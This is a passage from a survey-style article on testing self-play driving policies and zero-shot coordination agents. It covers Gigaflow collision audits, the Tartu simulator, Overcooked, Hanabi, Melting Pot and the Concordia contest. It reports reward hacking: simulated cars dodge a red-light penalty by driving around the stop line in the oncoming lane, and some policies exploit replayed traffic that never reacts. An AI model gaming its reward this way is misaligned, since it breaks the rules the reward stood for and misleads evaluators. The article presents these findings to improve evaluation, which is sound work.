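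Cusumano-Towner and colleagues reviewed all 15 collisions the policy had in 1,118 nuPlan scenarios. They attributed nine to sensor noise or invalid starts, such as a vehicle appearing inside the policy's car. In four, a recorded pedestrian walked into the car while it was stopped or taking evasive action. In the remaining two, another vehicle had run a red light.

The 44,097 Waymax scenarios included 187 collisions. The researchers attributed 104 to unavoidable behaviour by the rule-based cars, such as swerving into the policy's car, and 78 to scenes that began with a collision in progress. They judged the remaining five to be avoidable and the policy's fault.

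The people who built the policy made these judgements, which greatly change the result. Counting every collision gives one in 236 scenarios, while counting only the five gives one in 8,819. The researchers published videos of all the collisions for others to check. The benchmark also produces some collisions of its own, because the recorded human drivers have a collision rate of 0.61% in it, compared with 0.43% for Gigaflow. But the researchers' stated aim was a defensive driver that stays safe even when others drive erratically, so the 104 collisions with badly behaved cars most need a second opinion. Reviewers from outside the team could have applied a written rule without knowing which policy was driving.

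The benchmark also contains little driving. The Waymax scenarios last 8 seconds each, or about 98 hours in total. Each covers less than 100 metres, so together they cover less than 4,410 km, which is less than a fifth of the San Francisco figure for the distance between human crashes.

A benchmark's scoring rules also limit the evidence it can provide. nuPlan does not penalize red-light violations, so a high score does not show whether a car stops at red lights.

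### Traffic rules that the reward missed

In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) tried to build a similar system for the Estonian city of Tartu, where they hope to run it on a real car. They trained on a detailed map of the city with 436 km of lanes. Their policies scored between 17 and 30 out of 100 on three sets of CARLA routes, where Gigaflow had scored between 92 and 99.

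This isn't strong evidence against Gigaflow, because their networks were a tenth the size of Gigaflow's and their longest training run covered 630 years of driving, compared with Gigaflow's 9,500. The failures are still informative because the researchers watched recordings to find out what caused them.

One was a case of reward hacking. The simulator penalised a car for crossing a stop line on red, but the line covered only the lane entering the junction. Some cars went through the red light without a penalty by using the oncoming lane to drive around the line. This explained about 16% of the 110 red-light violations the researchers reviewed. Most of the others arose because CARLA also penalises a car that has crossed the line in time but isn't fully inside the junction when the light turns red.

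The Tartu simulator would have recorded none of the drives around the line as violations. A test that uses the same rule as the reward can't expose a flaw in that rule, so evaluators need a separately defined failure criterion.

Sisask and colleagues also tested which car gives way. In 63 scenarios, they set two copies of the policy on course to collide where a side road joined a main road or roundabout. A line across the side road meant that the car there had to yield. The copies never collided, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of cases, and hiding the line from the cars changed what happened in only one scenario. The copies had their own convention for who goes first, unrelated to the road markings. A human driver on the main road would expect to go first, and counting collisions between copies does not reveal this mismatch.

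The reward had no term for yielding at these lines, and the researchers had not found a general way to compute whether a car had yielded. The reward also had no term for giving way to pedestrians. The policy stopped for 39% of pedestrians waiting at a crossing. When a pedestrian was already walking across, it drove over the crossing in front of them 15% of the time.

Randomising a reward weight does not necessarily change how anyone drives, so in the same experiments Sisask and colleagues compared the weights with events late in training. Their collision weights were spread evenly from 0 to 1. Drivers with a weight below 0.1 should appear in about 19% of random pairs, but they appeared in 49% of collisions, so the low weights did produce careless drivers. For leaving the road, weights above 0.25 made no visible difference, so three quarters of that range added no variety.

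Randomising how vehicles handle also mattered. The researchers changed each car's response to steering and acceleration by up to 10% and hid the change from the policy. Policies trained without this variation steered so badly in CARLA that they made no real progress.

In *TerraZero*, Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (2026) criticise Gigaflow for building its maps by distorting a few synthetic road networks, and for leaving out construction zones, clusters of crashed vehicles and jaywalking pedestrians. Their simulator takes road layouts from recorded data, but not the recorded drivers' behaviour. It places a random mix of these hazards and rule-based road users on the roads, and uses different movement models for cars, trucks, cyclists and pedestrians.

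The resulting policy was trained without human demonstrations and ranked first on both a standard nuPlan test and InterPlan, a benchmark of rare and difficult interactions. But its training included rule-based traffic, and nuPlan's cars are also rule-based, so the nuPlan result is weaker evidence of how the policy would handle drivers who don't follow simple rules.

### Self-play with thirty minutes of human driving

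Training on a wider range of hazards doesn't make a policy drive as people expect. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) argue that self-play can produce driving that works well among copies of the same policy but is "alien" to people. A reward for arriving safely doesn't determine which side of the road a car uses, or even whether it drives forwards. They argue that Gigaflow avoided this only through nine carefully tuned reward terms and extensive randomisation, which take a lot of work and may need redoing for each new setting. Eugene Vinitsky is an author of both this paper and the Gigaflow paper.

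Their alternative keeps the reward minimal, with 1 point for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. The human habits come from a separate model, which they trained to imitate 30 minutes of driving by the people at the wheel of Waymo's recording cars. They then froze this model, $\tau$, and trained a new policy $\pi$ by self-play, with a penalty for straying from it:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{PPO}}(\theta) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{o}\left[\sum_a \tau(a \mid o)\, \log \frac{\tau(a \mid o)}{\pi_\theta(a \mid o)}\right]$$

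The first term is the ordinary self-play training loss. The sum in the second term is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which is zero when the two models' action probabilities match and grows as those probabilities move further apart. The weight $\lambda$ is 0.075.

If the human model waits at a merge 80% of the time, a policy that waits 70% of the time has a divergence of about 0.03, while one that waits 10% of the time has a divergence of about 1.36. The policy can still depart from human habits, but only where the extra reward outweighs the penalty.

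Driving alone among replayed traffic, the human model reached its goal without colliding or leaving the road in only 37% of scenes. The driving skill came from self-play, and the human data guided training towards familiar habits, much as a few observations did in Lerer and Peysakhovich's traffic grid.

Cornelisse and colleagues tested the policies in 10,000 scenes they had kept out of training. The policy drove one car while every other road user repeated its recorded movements:

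| Outcome among replayed traffic | Self-play alone | With 30 minutes of human data |
|---|---|---|
| At-fault collision | 2.1% | 0.7% |
| Any collision | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| Left the road | 0.6% | 1.4% |
| Reached the goal with none of these | 96.7% | 96.8% |

Adding human data to self-play reduced at-fault collisions by two thirds. A model trained only by imitation, on 52 days of recordings, had an at-fault collision rate of 1.6%. Collisions were also milder for the policy with human data, with 2% involving a change in speed of more than 15 mph, compared with 23% for self-play alone. But this policy left the road more often, and its overall success rate was practically the same. The trade may be worthwhile for someone worried about hitting other road users.

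Under the fault rule, a collision is the policy's fault if the other vehicle was in front of the policy's car and the car was moving towards it. Unlike the Gigaflow audit, the rule applies the same test to every policy, so a reviewer's sympathies cannot affect the result. However, it misses collisions in which the policy's car cuts in sharply and is hit from behind.

Some of the improvement may come from driving more slowly. The policy trained by self-play alone took 3.8 seconds on average to finish a scene, and the policy trained with human data took 6.4. With the discount factor used, reaching the goal is worth 0.68 points after 3.8 seconds and 0.53 after 6.4, so the reward favors finishing quickly and the human model counteracts this. Training a third policy without human data but with a penalty for speeding would show how much of the benefit comes from human habits and how much from lower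 speed.

The policy with the 2.1% rate was trained with a minimal reward and without Gigaflow's randomised driving styles, so its result also isn't a test of Gigaflow. Nobody has run the two systems in the same test with the same rule for assigning fault.

### More maps mattered more than human data

Each training scene supplies a piece of road and a set of starting positions, without requiring the policy to imitate anyone. With 30 minutes of human data, the at-fault rate fell from 14% after training on 10 scenes to 0.7% after training on 50,000. Cornelisse and colleagues also tested the policies on the 200 scenes in which the recording car's path crossed the most other paths:

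| Scenes used in training | At-fault rate, self-play alone | At-fault rate, with 30 minutes of human data |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 46.2% | 34.6% |
| 100 | 29.9% | 18.0% |
| 1,000 | 7.6% | 5.9% |
| 10,000 | 4.1% | 2.4% |
| 50,000 | 4.9% | 2.6% |

Increasing the number of scenes from 10 to 10,000 cut the rate by more than 90% in both columns. Human data helped in every row, but it couldn't make up for a lack of maps. Adding scenes beyond 10,000 brought no further gain, perhaps because most recorded scenes contain little interaction and extra ones rarely add a difficult merge.

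The table also shows how much a failure rate depends on the choice of test scenes. The policy that had a 0.7% failure rate in ordinary scenes had a 2.6% rate in these scenes. A developer who reports only the 0.7% rate is describing typical driving, in which a car often meets nobody whose path crosses its own.

### Why replayed drivers are weak stand-ins for people

A replayed driver responds to the car that made the recording. Suppose a van pulled out because that car had slowed to let it in. If the policy arrives two seconds earlier in the test, the replayed van still pulls out and hits it, whereas a real driver would have looked and waited.

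Replayed cars can't brake for the policy, so replay can count collisions that people would have prevented. This may explain why collisions that the fault rule did not blame on the policy rose from 0.6% of scenes to 1.3% when the policy had human data. A policy that waits more often may get hit more often by replayed cars.

Replay can also hide danger. If the policy cuts in front of someone, a real driver might brake hard and cause a pile-up, or swerve towards a cyclist. The replayed driver keeps to the recorded path, which was safe at the time. A policy could therefore drive in ways that would provoke dangerous reactions on a real road and still pass the test, provided it never hit anyone.

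Controllers can learn to exploit replayed traffic because it never reacts to them. Cornelisse and colleagues trained some policies against replayed drivers. These policies had at-fault rates of 0.2–0.3% in replayed traffic, lower than any self-play policy's, but 0.8–1.2% among copies of themselves. A developer who used replay for both training and testing would have chosen these policies over the self-play ones.

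Rule-based drivers do react, but mainly to whatever is in front of them. On the 200 difficult scenes with IDM traffic, adding 30 minutes of human data reduced at-fault collisions only from 3.8% to 2.8%, and the policy with three hours of data had a rate of 3.6%. Each figure has a standard error of about 0.4 points, so the benefit is much less certain than with replayed human traffic. Human habits would plausibly help most among recorded humans, particularly as the training and test recordings come from the same dataset. Neither kind of traffic tests how the policy would interact with drivers from a country with different habits.

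### Simulated drivers that react

A better test partner would both behave like a person and respond to the controller. Chang, Rangesh and colleagues (2025), in *SPACER*, train such drivers by self-play, using a large existing model of human driving as a guide. At every step, a driver earns extra reward according to how likely the model considers its action:

$$r_t = r_t^{\text{task}} + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)$$

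The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ takes the whole scene as input, while each driver observes only its surroundings. The model also scores every driver separately at each moment, which makes it easier to tell how much each one contributed to a shared outcome.

SPACeR also adds a divergence penalty, but in the opposite direction from the one Cornelisse and colleagues use. Their penalty is large when the policy neglects something people often do, while SPACeR's is large when the policy does something people rarely do. A driver trained with SPACeR can therefore settle on one human habit and ignore the others, which is acceptable in a single car but could leave a population of test drivers with too little variety.

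SPACeR scored 0.741 for realism on a benchmark that compares simulated traffic with recordings, while self-play without the guide scored 0.710 and the best imitation model scored 0.766. SPACeR ran about ten times faster than the imitation models, which matters when a test needs millions of encounters. Chang and colleagues report that SPACeR's traffic produces fewer false collisions when it is used to test other driving systems, because the simulated drivers get out of the way as people would.

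The method needs a model trained on a large amount of human driving, so it can't be used for a new kind of vehicle. Realism scores are also a coarse measure. On an earlier version of the benchmark, a policy that left every road user parked scored 0.50, while Gigaflow scored 0.62. A high score doesn't imply safety either. In Cornelisse and colleagues' experiments, the imitation model was more realistic than the self-play policy that used human data, but it hit replayed traffic more often.

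### Training on easy scenarios and on hard ones

Designers also control a scenario's difficulty, often without measuring it. In *Brittle by Design?*, Çetinkaya, Khodadadian and Topcu (2026) trained a coordinator to direct ten simulated firefighting aircraft. Every ten minutes, it chose a tactic for each aircraft, such as protecting buildings or following the fire front. The aircraft picked their own targets by fixed rules, so only the coordinator learned.

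The researchers built one scenario around the Palisades fire of January 2025 in California, and another around an imaginary fire in the Pyrenees. The aircraft and tactics were the same in both. Each coordinator trained on 150,000 simulated fires and then faced the same 1,000 test fires in each place:

| Coordinator | Fires contained, Palisades | Fires contained, Pyrenees |
|---|---|---|
| Trained in Palisades | 98.1% | 6.2% |
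| Trained in Pyrenees | 95.5% | 15.5% |
| Random tactics | 87.9% | 5.5% |
| Fixed rule | 87.4% | 7.5% |

The Palisades coordinator was the best of the four in its own scenario but little better than random choice in the Pyrenees. In Palisades, the Pyrenees coordinator did only 2.6 percentage points worse than the Palisades coordinator. Çetinkaya and colleagues describe that gap as not significant, but their own comparison of the two coordinators' damage scores gives $p = 0.0012$, so the difference is probably real, though small.

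An easy scenario may give the learner little reason to improve. In Palisades, random tactics already contain 88% of fires, so few training episodes reward a better choice. Poor tactics fail more often against the Pyrenees fires, and what the coordinator learns from them still works when the fire is easier to control.

The coordinators may have been more brittle because their inputs included a label for the scenario. A coordinator trained in one scenario never received the other's label, so its network had no chance to learn how to handle it. This affected both specialists, so it doesn't by itself explain why one of them performed so much better.

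Two scenarios can't establish a general rule that skills transfer from hard to easy, but a third, on the Greek island of Salamis, fits the pattern. The researchers scored each mission by the damage prevented, with 1 as the best possible result. In Salamis, the coordinator trained on the Pyrenees scenario averaged 0.785. The one trained on the Palisades scenario averaged 0.381, which was worse than random tactics at 0.420. A coordinator trained on both scenarios at once did best, with 0.824, and it had also matched each specialist on the scenario that specialist was trained on.

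The order of training mattered too. The coordinator did worse in both places when it trained on the same number of fires but saw all the Palisades fires first and all the Pyrenees fires afterwards. It may have partly forgotten the first scenario while learning the second.

A hard scenario can also give misleading results if it varies too little. One coordinator trained on Pyrenees fires that always started at the same point. It averaged 0.927 when the fire started there but −0.069 when the starting point varied. A coordinator trained with varied starting points averaged 0.017 in the varied test.

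Easy scenarios make poor tests for a related reason. When the researchers gave Palisades milder weather, every policy, including random tactics, scored between 0.995 and 0.996. A developer who tested only in those conditions would have seen excellent results but couldn't have told a trained coordinator from a random one. Running a deliberately poor controller through the same test is a simple way to check whether a high score reflects skill.

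## Testing coordination with unfamiliar partners

*Zero-shot coordination* is the ability to work with an unfamiliar partner without practising together first. A self-driving car needs it when it meets an unfamiliar vehicle at a junction, because it gets only one attempt. The easiest test is *cross-play*, in which developers train the same algorithm several times and pair agents from different runs, in place of real strangers.

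### The cross-play table

The procedure has four steps:

1. Train several runs separately, with the same algorithm, reward and simulator but different random seeds.
2. Freeze the agents and pair every run with every other run, and with itself, for many episodes. If the two roles differ, such as a car on the main road and a car on the side road, let each agent play both.
3. Enter the average scores in a table, with a row for the run in one role and a column for the run in the other.
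4. Compare the diagonal, where both agents come from the same run, with the remaining cells.

Suppose four runs learn to pass an oncoming car. Runs 1 and 2 learn to pass on the left, and runs 3 and 4 on the right. A pair scores 1 for passing safely and 0 for a crash:

| | Run 1 (left) | Run 2 (left) | Run 3 (right) | Run 4 (right) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Run 1 (left)** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Run 2 (left)** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
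| **Run 3 (right)** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Run 4 (right)** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The diagonal averages 1. Of the twelve other cells, four contain a 1, so the cross-play average is 4/12, or 0.33.

Four runs are too few for a reliable estimate. If each run is equally likely to settle on either side, two runs agree half the time, so the true cross-play score is 0.5. But one time in eight, all four runs pick the same side and every pair gets a perfect score. With ten runs, the chance of that is one in 512. Playing more games per pair doesn't help, because the uncertainty comes from the number of runs.

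The average also doesn't show how success varies between pairs. Twelve pairs that each succeed a third of the time would average 0.33 too, but that would suggest clumsy driving, whereas blocks of ones and zeros suggest clashing conventions. For a safety test, developers should record collisions in a second table.

When a run trains several different agents, like the drones that learned together, the test needs two same-run scores for each agent, one with its training partners and one with copies of itself.

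### Overcooked and models of human players

Much of this research uses a simplified version of the video game Overcooked that Carroll, Shah and colleagues built to test coordination in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019). Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it for a shared reward of 20 points. The original version has five kitchens, some so cramped that the cooks easily block each other.

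The researchers recorded pairs of people playing, which gave about 16 usable games per kitchen. They split the recordings in half and trained an imitation model on each half. One model served as a fixed training partner for a reinforcement learning agent, and the other as a held-out test partner. Training with a model of human play teaches the agent the arbitrary conventions people already use.

Agents trained by self-play did very well when paired with copies of themselves and far worse with the held-out model. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they usually relied on everyone moving in the same direction and kept bumping into a partner who came the other way. In a kitchen with two pots, they used only one and waited beside it while their partner filled the other.

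Sixty people then played all five kitchens, each person with one type of agent. The agent trained with the human model scored higher than the self-play agents in three kitchens and about the same as the best alternative in the other two. Its advantage was smaller than when the partner was the imitation model. Carroll and colleagues suggest that people learn the path of an agent that doesn't yield and keep out of its way, which the imitation model can't do. If so, the team's score depends partly on how well the person adapts to the agent. A similar test on a road would record few collisions if other drivers kept braking for the agent.

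The researchers also excluded 41 games, either because the recording was broken or because the person wasn't cooperating. Some people seemed to get in the agent's way on purpose to see what it would do. With those games included, the advantage over self-play narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06). Excluding uncooperative players is reasonable when comparing teamwork, but a safety test should include them, because people will also get in a delivery robot's way on purpose.

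### Other-Play

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) coined the term "cross-play" in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* and proposed a way to avoid arbitrary conventions without human data. They illustrate it with a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers. If they choose the same lever, they receive its payoff, and otherwise they get nothing. The payoff is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth.

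Consider a game in which two players each choose one of ten levers without talking. If they choose the same lever, they each get a payoff of 1 for any of nine identical levers, or 0.9 for the tenth. If they choose different levers, they get nothing. Self-play settles on one of the nine because they pay more. A stranger who reasoned the same way would pick the same lever one time in nine, for an expected payoff of 0.11. The 0.9 lever is the only one that both players can single out without talking, so strangers who both choose it get 0.9 every time.

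Other-play finds this answer by changing the training objective. Let $\Phi$ be the set of the game's *symmetries*, the ways of relabelling it that leave its rules and rewards unchanged. The algorithm looks for the policy that does best with a randomly relabelled copy of itself:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim \Phi}\big[J(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2))\big]$$

Here $\pi^1$ and $\pi^2$ are the policy's instructions for the two players. Relabelling can swap any of the nine equal levers, so a player who prefers one of them matches the partner's choice only one time in nine. The 0.9 lever stays fixed under relabelling because no other lever has the same payoff.

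In the card game Hanabi, the five colours are interchangeable. Hu and colleagues therefore shuffled the colours separately for each player during training, which stops a hint of "blue" from becoming a private code. They trained 12 agents with each of four methods, using four network designs and three seeds, and played 10,000 games for each pair. A perfect score is 25:

| Training method | Same-run average | Cross-play average |
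|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| With other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| With card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| With both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The four methods score within 0.2 points of each other in self-play but differ by almost 20 points in cross-play. Card prediction, an extra training task in which the agent guesses whether each of its own cards is playable, helped more than other-play alone, although it has nothing to do with symmetry. Hu and colleagues attribute this to agents relying more on solid information and less on codes, but the task was specific to Hanabi.

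Other-play removes only the conventions that relabelling disturbs. One agent it produced used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". This convention treats all colours alike, so relabelling them does not change it.

The algorithm also needs a list of the symmetries in advance. Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, note that finding these symmetries is computationally hard and propose an alternative. A first agent learns to play with a partner that acts at random, a second learns to play with the first, and so on. Hu and colleagues had tried this without success, but Cui and colleagues found that training all the agents at the same time made it competitive.

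*Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) describes a method that learns the symmetries, including changes beyond relabelling, as long as they leave a good policy's score almost the same. In Hanabi, applying 11 learned transformations lowered the average score from 23.59 to 23.34. Many driving conventions, such as how long a driver pauses to let another go first, would still be hard to express as any kind of symmetry.

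### High cross-play scores and low scores with people

Hu and colleagues also asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with each of two bots. The first was the best self-play bot available, chosen for its cross-play score. It averaged 23.99 with itself and 20.99 with agents that differed only in their random seed. With people, it averaged 9.15, and 85% of its games ended early because the pair made three mistakes. The second was the best other-play bot, which averaged 15.75 with people and lost 45% of its games this way.

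The self-play bot trained by Hu and colleagues scored 21 out of 25 in cross-play but 9 with people. Runs of one algorithm share a network design, a reward, a simulator and a way of exploring, which can lead them all to the same odd habit. Cross-play doesn't reveal the habit because every partner has it. If all four runs in the passing example had learned to keep left, every cell in the table would contain a 1, but the cars would still be dangerous in a country that drives on the right. Hu and colleagues treat good cross-play as necessary for playing well with people, and their bot's scores show that it isn't sufficient.

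Agents trained with the same reward function can share habits that people lack, even when their training runs differ in other ways. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of an agent paired with a human cook who dislikes onions and makes only tomato soup. The agent had trained with many partners, but all of them acted only to maximise the score. It ignored what the cook was doing and added onions to the tomatoes, which made the soup worthless.

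### Training with partners of varied skill

That agent came from *fictitious co-play*, a method that Strouse, McKee and colleagues at DeepMind introduced in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021). The method first trains 32 agents in separate self-play runs and saves three versions of each: untrained, halfway to its final score, and fully trained. It then trains a new agent with all 96 frozen partners.

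Partners from separate training runs follow different conventions, so no single convention works with all of them. The new agent has to watch its partner and adapt, which it can do because its network has a memory. It can't wait for the partners to adapt instead, because they are frozen. Versions saved early in training serve as less skilled partners.

The clumsy partners turned out to matter most. The researchers counted soups delivered per game with three kinds of held-out partner:

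| Test partner | All saved versions | Fully trained versions only |
|---|---|---|
| Model of human play | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| Self-play agents from new runs | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 |

Varying the partners' network designs as well brought no further gain. The last row is the weakest evidence because a third of the training partners were themselves untrained, as Strouse and colleagues acknowledge. The second row has a milder version of the same problem, because the same procedure produced the training and test partners. The first row is more convincing because the agent had never trained with human data, yet it did better with the human model than an agent that had trained with a similar model.

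The result held with 114 people, who each played 20 one-minute games with a mixture of agents. Teams with the co-play agent delivered the most soups, and people preferred it to every alternative. It also split its work between two pots much as people did, while the other agents strongly favoured one. The researchers warn that a more complex game might need an unrealistic number of partners.

*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023) tries to get more variety from fewer partners by rewarding each new partner for scoring badly in cross-play with the earlier ones. In a study with 25 people in the ring-shaped kitchen, the paper's agent was the only one of four to beat the average score people got with an expert human partner, though the difference was barely significant (p = 0.045).

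### Where to find held-out partners

People are the right test partners for a system that will work with people, but they are expensive and never play the same way twice. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *ZSC-Eval*, rate the common alternatives by cost and coverage. The table combines their cost ratings with what the experiments so far suggest about each source:

| Test partner | Cost | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
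|---|---|---|---|
| Other runs of the same algorithm | Low | Conventions that vary by chance | Habits that all the runs share |
| Agents from other algorithms | Low | Habits of one training method | Habits that come from a shared reward or simulator |
| Scripted agents | High | How the controller handles a specified behaviour | Behaviour that nobody thought to script |
| Models of people | Medium | Clashes with common human habits | How people adapt, and what they do in unusual situations |
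| People | High | Performance in the intended use | Rare failures, and faults that people compensate for |

Scripted agents take a lot of work because an expert has to write new ones for every task. Agents that act at random take almost no work to create and are certainly unfamiliar, but they test little besides whether the controller can do the task alone. None of these partners is designed to make the controller fail, so testing against one that is requires an adversarial policy.

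It makes sense to start with cross-play, because a poor result there is reason enough to stop, and to save the games with people for controllers that have passed the tests that take less effort to run. Wang, Zhang and colleagues warn that pairing agents from several algorithms can favour whichever one trained with similar partners, as may have happened in the drone races.

ZSC-Eval is their toolkit for building a more balanced set of partners. It first generates candidates by giving each one the game's normal reward plus a bonus or penalty for certain events, such as picking up a dish:

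$$r_{\mathbf{w}} = r + \mathbf{w} \cdot \boldsymbol{\phi}(s, \mathbf{a})$$

The vector $\boldsymbol{\phi}$ records which events have just happened, and the random weights $\mathbf{w}$ determine which events the candidate is rewarded or penalized for. Keeping the normal reward $r$ prevents candidates from sabotaging the game. Each candidate trains with a teammate that receives only the normal reward. The teammate therefore learns an approximate *best response*, the policy that scores highest with that candidate.

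ZSC-Eval then selects candidate partners whose best responses differ. Two cooks may behave differently but need the same help, for example if one refuses to touch dishes and the other is slow with them, so testing with both would count one skill twice. The toolkit describes each best response by how often each event occurs, computes a similarity $K_{ij}$ for every pair, and favours sets of partners for which the matrix of these similarities has a large determinant.

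For two partners, each with a self-similarity of 1, the determinant is $1 - K_{12}^2$, where $K_{12}$ is the similarity between their best responses. A similarity of 0.9 gives a determinant of 0.19, while a similarity of 0.2 gives 0.96, so the less similar pair makes a much more varied test. The final set also includes partly trained versions of the selected partners.

ZSC-Eval divides an agent's score with each partner by the score of the best response to that partner. Suppose an agent earns 150 points with a partner whose best response earns 200, and 2 points with a partner whose best response earns 20. The resulting ratios are 0.75 and 0.10, which show that the agent can hardly work with the second partner. Its average score of 76 points barely reflects that failure.

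The variety of partners still depends on the list of events. If the list contains no event for hesitating in a doorway, no weight can produce a partner with that habit. Gigaflow's random reward weights limit its simulated drivers in the same way.

### Melting Pot

Overcooked and Hanabi are purely cooperative, but most shared spaces also involve some competition. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced a test suite that covers both cooperation and competition. It contains more than 80 scenarios for 2 to 16 players, and most of its worlds have around eight players. A second version followed in 2022.

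Each scenario combines a world with a *background population*, a fixed set of agents that the researchers trained and reserved for testing. Developers may train in the world for as long as they like, but never with the background agents. In one world, players earn rewards by picking berries, which stop growing unless somebody cleans the river. In another, apples never grow back in a patch that the players have picked bare.

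Leibo and colleagues describe the problem as a car manufacturer would face it. A company doesn't know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic, so Melting Pot tests agents in several proportions:

- In *visitor* mode, the agents under test are a minority among background agents and often have to pick up the local conventions.
- In *resident* mode, they are the majority, and the test is whether their way of doing things survives a few newcomers.
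- In *universalisation* mode, every player is a copy of the same agent, which exposes behaviour that works only as long as others don't do it.

Universalisation is useful for diagnosis, but it involves no unfamiliar partners, and developers could train for it directly. The suite also draws the agents under test independently from the trained group, so if one particular agent in that group always cleans the river, a test team may have no cleaner or several.

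The main finding was that training agents to maximise the group's total reward often made them less robust with unfamiliar partners than training each to maximise its own. Perhaps agents that share a reward learn to rely on others doing their part, which unfamiliar partners have no reason to do. Developers of cooperative systems often choose a shared reward, so they have reason to test how well it works with unfamiliar partners before relying on it.

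The main score is the average reward of the agents under test, excluding the background agents, so a car that forced everyone else to brake could score very well. Leibo and colleagues suggest also measuring whether the background agents are worse off, as an indication of how people might fare. This second measure is more relevant to a safety claim.

### Adapting to a partner during play

A policy with a fixed habit can coordinate only if its partner happens to share that habit. Recent methods try to identify what kind of partner the agent has and adapt its behavior to match.

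*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) presents one called TALENTS. It sorts recorded games into clusters of similar playing style and trains an agent to work with each cluster. During a game, a model of every cluster predicts the partner's next action. If cluster $c$ gave the action that the partner actually took a probability of $p_c$, its weight changes in two steps:

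$$\tilde{w}_c \propto w_c\, p_c^{\,\eta}, \qquad w_c \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,\tilde{w}_c + \frac{\alpha}{K}$$

The agent then plays as it learned to play with the cluster that has the largest weight. The constant $\eta$ sets how fast the weights change. The second step gives each of the $K$ clusters a small share of the total weight, so none drops out.

Suppose there are two clusters, $\eta = 1$, and each of the partner's actions has a probability of 0.8 under the first cluster and 0.2 under the second. After ten actions, the second cluster's weight is about a millionth of the first's. If the partner then switches to the second cluster's style, the agent needs more than ten further actions to favor that cluster. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the second cluster's weight never falls below 0.025, and the agent switches after three actions. In the experiments, a version without the sharing step scored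 lower after a change of partner halfway through a game.

The researchers tested TALENTS with 12 held-out partners in four kitchens. In three kitchens, it had the highest average score regardless of which of three populations it had trained on, though one of those leads was only 648 to 640, well within the margin of error. In the fourth, where neither cook can make soup alone, a simpler agent did better for all three training populations. In a study with 119 people, for which the researchers slowed all the agents to human speed, teams with TALENTS scored higher than teams with either of two alternatives.

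The paper argues that with a truly new partner, the agent will do no worse than the best response to the most similar style it knows. But the mathematical guarantee covers only how well the agent predicts its partner's actions, not the team's score or collisions. The paper lists as a limitation that the agent can only really handle partners who resemble those in its training data.

Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2026), in *CooT*, use a longer memory. Their agent is a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, and it reads the last five games with the current partner before choosing each action. It learned from recordings of 36 best responses, each playing with its own partner, and its weights don't change during testing. The researchers compared it with seven other agents over 50 consecutive games with each test partner, using ZSC-Eval's relative score:

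| Overcooked kitchen | CooT | Best of the other agents |
|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Bothway Coordination | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Coordination Ring | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Coordination Ring, several recipes | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| Counter Circuit | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Average of all five | 0.57 | 0.44 |

CooT clearly outperforms the alternatives in the kitchens that demand the most coordination. In the other three, it does about as well as the best alternative, although no single alternative does well in every kitchen. In a study with 36 people, CooT teams scored 63.5 on average, compared with 53.0 for the next best, and half the participants chose CooT as their favourite partner.

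All the simulated test partners came from the same generated pool as the training partners, so those results show gains only with new partners of a familiar kind. CooT also needs time to adapt. Its scores rose over roughly the first 15 games with a partner, and when the researchers swapped one partner for another, it took up to six games to recover. That may be fine for a robot that works with the same colleague every day. But two cars at a junction will probably never meet again, so only the first-game score matters for them, and a 50-game average doesn't show it.

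### Language-model agents with unfamiliar partners

The Concordia contest applied Melting Pot's approach to agents that communicate in ordinary language. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai et al., 2025) reports the results of the 2024 contest, in which 25 teams submitted agents. The scenarios included haggling over fruit, organising a strike and agreeing with friends on a pub. The teams practised on public scenarios, and the organisers then ran the agents in 14 held-out scenarios with background characters the teams had not seen.

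The average score was 0.426 on a scale from the worst possible result to the best. Only five agents clearly beat a simple baseline. Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that required skills such as persuasion, negotiation or following conventions. Several teams said their agents had done much better on the public scenarios, which suggests the teams had tuned their agents too closely to those scenarios.

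Every team had to use the same small model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so the scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. The drop in scores from public to held-out scenarios is the more lasting result, because it can happen with any model when developers practise on a published test.

*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger models on nine very small games. In one, Alice sees either a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. A right guess earns them both 10 points and a wrong one loses them 10. Alice can switch a light on or off as a signal without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal himself.

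Removing the wall guarantees 5 points. If Bob reads the light correctly with probability $p$, signalling earns $20p - 10$ on average, so it is better only when $p$ is above 0.75. Two strangers with no agreed code have $p = 0.5$ and should remove the wall.

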